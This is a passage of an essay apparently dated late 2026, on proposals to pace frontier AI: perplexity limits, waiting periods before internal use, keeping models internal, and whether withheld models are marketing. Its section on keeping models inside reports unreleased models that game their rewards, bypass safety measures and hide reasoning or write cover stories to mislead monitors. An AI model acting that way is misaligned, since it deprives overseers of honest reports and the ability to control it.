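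Such a limit would apply to pretraining, the first stage of training, so it would restrict building regardless of what a company planned to sell. The limit is weak because developers can add a great deal of ability after pretraining. OpenAI acknowledges that teaching a model to reason at length does not lower its perplexity, and Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have done little to stop OpenAI from developing its reasoning models. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that different labs' scores are not directly comparable.

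In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead outlined a law that would let the government block internal training and internal use as well as releases. He also suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. This rule would restrict one kind of internal use, but not training or sales.

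If the waiting period had started when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, it would have ended between 25 April and 25 May. Anthropic would have had the model to itself for AI research for two to six weeks, instead of fifteen, before Fable 5 came out. The rule would need to cover customers too. Otherwise, a developer that released a model immediately would help rivals with their research while its own staff waited.

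In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate what these measures would achieve. The dates in the table are for the full automation of AI research and for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, required from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
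| 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, if kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Anthropic had also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland's model estimates that this delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime, much as OpenAI's chips had moved from Astra to other models. All of these estimates are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that a short rule about internal use, if it applied to every new model, could matter more than a longer delay to one training run.

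People who argue about a pause also need to settle who would take part. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is an objection to a pause that China does not join, and wants Amodei to say whether a pause that everyone joins would be desirable. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

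The objection that China would build AGI first applies to a pause in building AI, but not to a delay in releasing it. If the US stopped building while China continued, its capability lead would shrink each month, and a lead of several months would not last long. American companies that kept building but delayed releases would lose sales and influence abroad, but their capability lead need not shrink. It might even last longer, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to distil.

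### Keeping the strongest models inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, reported on a debate inside the two companies. More than two dozen sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that staff had found difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some people wanted to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

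The sources are anonymous, and their number does not show how many employees agree with them. But there is other evidence that the models exist. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's perplexity graph includes an internal model that scores better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Mills also writes that an unreleased "research" version of Claude produced November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Other press accounts had not specified whether that version was released.

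Her sources were alarmed for two technical reasons. Models trained by reinforcement learning get better at gaming their rewards as they get more capable, and may bypass safety measures if cheating earns a higher score. The most advanced internal models had also sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to mislead the people monitoring them. One researcher feared that smarter-than-human models would succeed in tricking people.

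Both problems arose inside the companies, before any release. They are good reasons to be careful about training and using such models, but they do not by themselves show that stopping at internal use is safe. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers how its own staff use models. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that the most worried researchers agree that even in-house testing and use are risky. The reply is convenient for Anthropic, which earns its money by selling models, but it is correct and applies equally to Anthropic's own Model 2.

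A better argument for keeping models inside the company is that fewer people use them there. A company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers, and it can shut a model down everywhere at once if nobody has built a business on it. Customers would also connect the model to many more systems that it could damage. The argument holds even if internal use is not safe, as long as it is safer than release. OpenAI's internal monitoring did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which is a reason for caution even about this weaker claim.

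Under the proposal that Mills describes, the public would still have some limited access. Companies could sell products for business, science or mathematics that use a private model without giving customers its general abilities. A customer might get a proof or a drug candidate but not the model that found it. This would extend what Anthropic already does with filters on Fable 5. Companies would release each narrow ability on its own date and never release the general model.

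Keeping its models internal would also leave the company in charge of what everyone else could do. Pachocki warned in September of extreme concentration of power in a world where a few people with a large computer could do work that once took thousands of experts. He was not discussing internal-only models, but such a policy would bring that world closer, because only the developer's own staff could use the best general-purpose AI. It would also conflict with OpenAI's stated aim of giving everyone a personal AGI. And if rival companies all kept their models private, outsiders could not use releases to judge whether one of them was pulling far ahead.

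Embedded evaluators could reduce this danger by telling the public or the government what a company had built. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but says the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. That access would be much more important under an internal-only policy, because customers and independent researchers could no longer examine the best models.

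How long the policy would protect the public depends on companies that have not adopted it. Open-weight developers would probably take longer to catch up with models they could not study or distil, but once one did, attackers would have the ability anyway.

### Is "too dangerous to release" marketing?

A company that calls a model too dangerous to release claims a remarkable achievement but gives the public no product to check it with. Some critics suspect this is the purpose. Alberto mentions people who read Amodei's September essay as "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" (Anthropic's sale of shares to the public), though he takes Amodei's worries at face value. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026) dismisses the November warnings as "AI FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). It notes that the warnings came days after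 Anthropic raised a record $94 billion in the IPO, and reports a charge that such scares protect the leading companies from competitors. The best-known critic it names is Sacks, who accused Anthropic's "safetyist" allies of wanting the government to control all models and chips.

These accusations are about motive, and none is specifically about Mythos Preview. Sacks could object to regulation even if he believed every claim about what the models can do. A company can also publicise a real danger because it is good for business. To show that the announcement of Mythos Preview was hype, a critic would need evidence that the model could not do what Anthropic said.

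The available evidence suggests otherwise. The AI Security Institute's tests confirmed the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's *2028* paper also reports that, with access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. The figure comes from Anthropic, and it doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the model's skill and how much to the extra effort people put into looking for bugs. But Firefox has users and developers outside Anthropic who would notice if the claim were badly wrong.

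This evidence supports the claim that Anthropic's model had a dangerous ability, but neither the institute's results nor Firefox's bug fixes can show which company built such a model first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable skill. Anyone who heard "too dangerous to release" and concluded that Anthropic was far ahead of everyone was assuming something about its rivals that the evidence did not show.

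The release of GPT-5.5 gives the critics a better argument than the share sale does. If OpenAI could sell a model of similar ability with filters, perhaps Anthropic could have too, and its caution was partly for show. Anthropic could answer that it needed time to build good filters, and it did release Fable 5 with strict ones two months later. It could also say that OpenAI took too great a risk. The dispute is then about how well the safeguards worked, which outsiders can test on a released model.

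Anthropic got some political use out of announcing Mythos Preview, even though the public could not buy it. The *2028* paper calls the model a "wake-up call" and uses it to argue for tighter export controls, quoting a Chinese analyst who compared it to a Gatling gun facing swords. But withholding a model reduces sales, unless the company lacks the chips to serve more customers anyway. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but outsiders cannot easily calculate how much it lost in this case.

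The marketing explanation fits some other unreleased models badly. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a risk report and played it down as a smaller step than Mythos Preview. The Wall Street Journal revealed the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, and few companies would try to attract customers by saying that their product disobeys instructions.

Whether the leaders can fairly be accused of wanting to keep competitors out depends on which rules they ask for. Audits and embedded evaluators cost money, which would burden a small developer more than Anthropic. A common limit on capability would have the opposite effect, because the leader would reach it first and have to stop, while its followers could keep building until they caught up. A company that wanted to protect its capability lead would be unwise to propose such a limit unless it expected to be exempt or believed that nobody would adopt it.
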